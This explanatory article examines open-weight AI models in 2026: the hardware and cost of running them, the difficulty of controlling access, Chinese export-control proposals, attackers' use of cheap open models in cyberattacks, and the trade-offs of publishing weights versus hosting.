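The largest open-weight models don't fit on an ordinary computer. The table shows how much memory the weights alone need and how many 80-gigabyte chips would hold them. Users often compress weights to half a byte each, which somewhat reduces the model's quality.

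| Model | At one byte per weight | At half a byte per weight | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller R1 version, 32 billion weights | 32 GB | 16 GB | 1 |
| R1, 671 billion weights | 671 GB | 336 GB | 5 to 9 |
| A model with 2 trillion weights | 2,000 GB | 1,000 GB | 13 to 25 |

A running model needs some memory beyond what its weights take up, and servers often hold eight chips each, so a user might rent 16 chips for the full R1 and 32 for the 2-trillion-weight model. At $2.50 per chip an hour, R1 would cost $40 an hour and the larger model $80. Most individuals couldn't afford to run either one all month, but a criminal group or a medium-sized company could. The smaller version of R1 fits on a good gaming card, and DeepSeek said this version matched OpenAI's o1-mini.

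Officials would struggle to control access to R1 through chips, because it can run on 16 of them, which fit in a cabinet. A frontier training cluster of 100,000 chips, by contrast, is large enough to see from space. A cloud company could check who its customers are but may not know which model they run on rented chips. Chip supply does limit how many agents someone can run at once, since 16 chips can run far fewer than 16,000 chips can.

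Many users don't need their own chips, because they can pay a company to run the model. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million tokens of R1's output at launch. Authorities have more control over hosted use than over private use, since the company running the model can see requests and block customers. But when many companies in different countries offer the same model, a customer blocked by one can try another.

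### Open-weight models in late 2026

The best open-weight models still come mainly from China. DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026. In August, Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* described Z.ai's GLM-5.2 as the best open model by some measures. Z.ai published its successor, GLM-5.3, the same month.

The gap between these models and the best hosted ones depends on the task. GLM-5.2 came close to the top American models on several benchmarks, according to Dawn's *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge*. In hacking, Moonshot's Kimi K3 was still far behind in July, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. In October, Epoch AI estimated the gap in cyber capabilities at six to seven months. If that gap applied to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, an open model with similar hacking skills would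 have been expected around October or November.

Chinese developers have started to limit what they release. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent and Moonshot reduced their latest models' offensive cyber abilities before release. Alibaba introduced its newest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. These changes could be more effective than a ban imposed after release, although attackers may be able to train some of the missing skills back into an open model.

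On October 16, China's government also proposed export controls on advanced AI models, with immediate registration for certain transfers abroad (ChinaTalk, *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*, 2026). The criteria include training compute of 10^26 FLOP, 2 trillion weights, and a place among the world's top ten models (Shivam, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, 2026). R1 would have fallen well short of the compute and size thresholds. It might have met the ranking criterion, but leaderboards usually rank a model after its release, so that criterion works only if the developer hosts the model before publishing the weights.

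The Chinese proposal would not restrict foreigners' access to hosted models, the kind of access that the American directive on Fable 5 cut off. China's approach makes more sense if the aim is to preserve the ability to change course.

In July, the White House favored banning particular Chinese open models over a blanket ban, The Decoder reports, citing The New York Times. OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter against regulating open-weight models, though OpenAI was reportedly lobbying in private to restrict Chinese ones. An American ban could stop Microsoft from selling access to a model but would not remove copies from servers abroad.

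### Attackers and cheap open models

In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers combined automated hacking tools with cheap open models or with model access bought from illicit resellers, according to O Liberal's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*. Some attacks broke into systems or knocked services offline. The security company CrowdStrike said in October that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organizations in 14 countries, according to Ding and Anderson.

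Open weights clearly help some attackers, but it is hard to say how much. The NCSC found that the attackers exploited familiar weaknesses, such as easily guessed passwords. According to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*, AI mainly made the attacks faster, and basic security still helps. Without open models, some attackers would have turned to the resellers. The resellers' suppliers could at least try to find and close the accounts involved, but nobody can revoke access to a downloaded model.

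Skilled groups probably gain more from open weights. The NCSC has observed Russian hackers adapting and retraining open models for their own intelligence needs, according to ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*. A hosted model's developer might notice such work and stop it.

### Whether anyone should be able to withdraw a model

The case for open weights became stronger in June 2026, when Fable 5's customers lost access because of a decision that had nothing to do with them. A Dawn article quotes one startup founder who afterward came to see open models as an alternative. A business with its own copy of R1 can't lose it to a government directive, a price increase or a developer's bankruptcy. The article also reports that the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on OpenRouter, a service that lets customers switch between models, fell from 55 to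 33 percent between January and June. Most of that period came before Fable 5's customers lost access, so price was probably a bigger reason for the drop.

Open weights also help researchers. CAISI could test how both hosted and open models behave, but outsiders need the weights to examine a model's internal workings or retrain it. Perplexity could remove R1's censorship without DeepSeek's permission, but if R1 had only been hosted, users would have had to wait for DeepSeek to change it. Publishing the weights also prevents one company or government from deciding alone who may use a model and for what.

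These benefits are considerable for a model like R1, whose abilities were close to those of models already on sale. They are a weaker reason to publish a model with hacking skills like those of Mythos 5. Customers may lose access to a hosted model for a few weeks if it is withdrawn by mistake, as happened with Fable 5, but published weights cannot be recalled. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, expects China to reach a similar conclusion and keep Mythos-level models closed.

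A developer could get many of the benefits of both approaches by hosting a model for several months before publishing its weights. During that time, researchers could find problems that testers had missed, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable 5, and the developer could still fix them. Software companies would also have time to repair the flaws the model finds. Before publishing GLM-5.3's weights, Z.ai took a step in this direction by carrying out security reviews and warning organizations about vulnerabilities in their systems.
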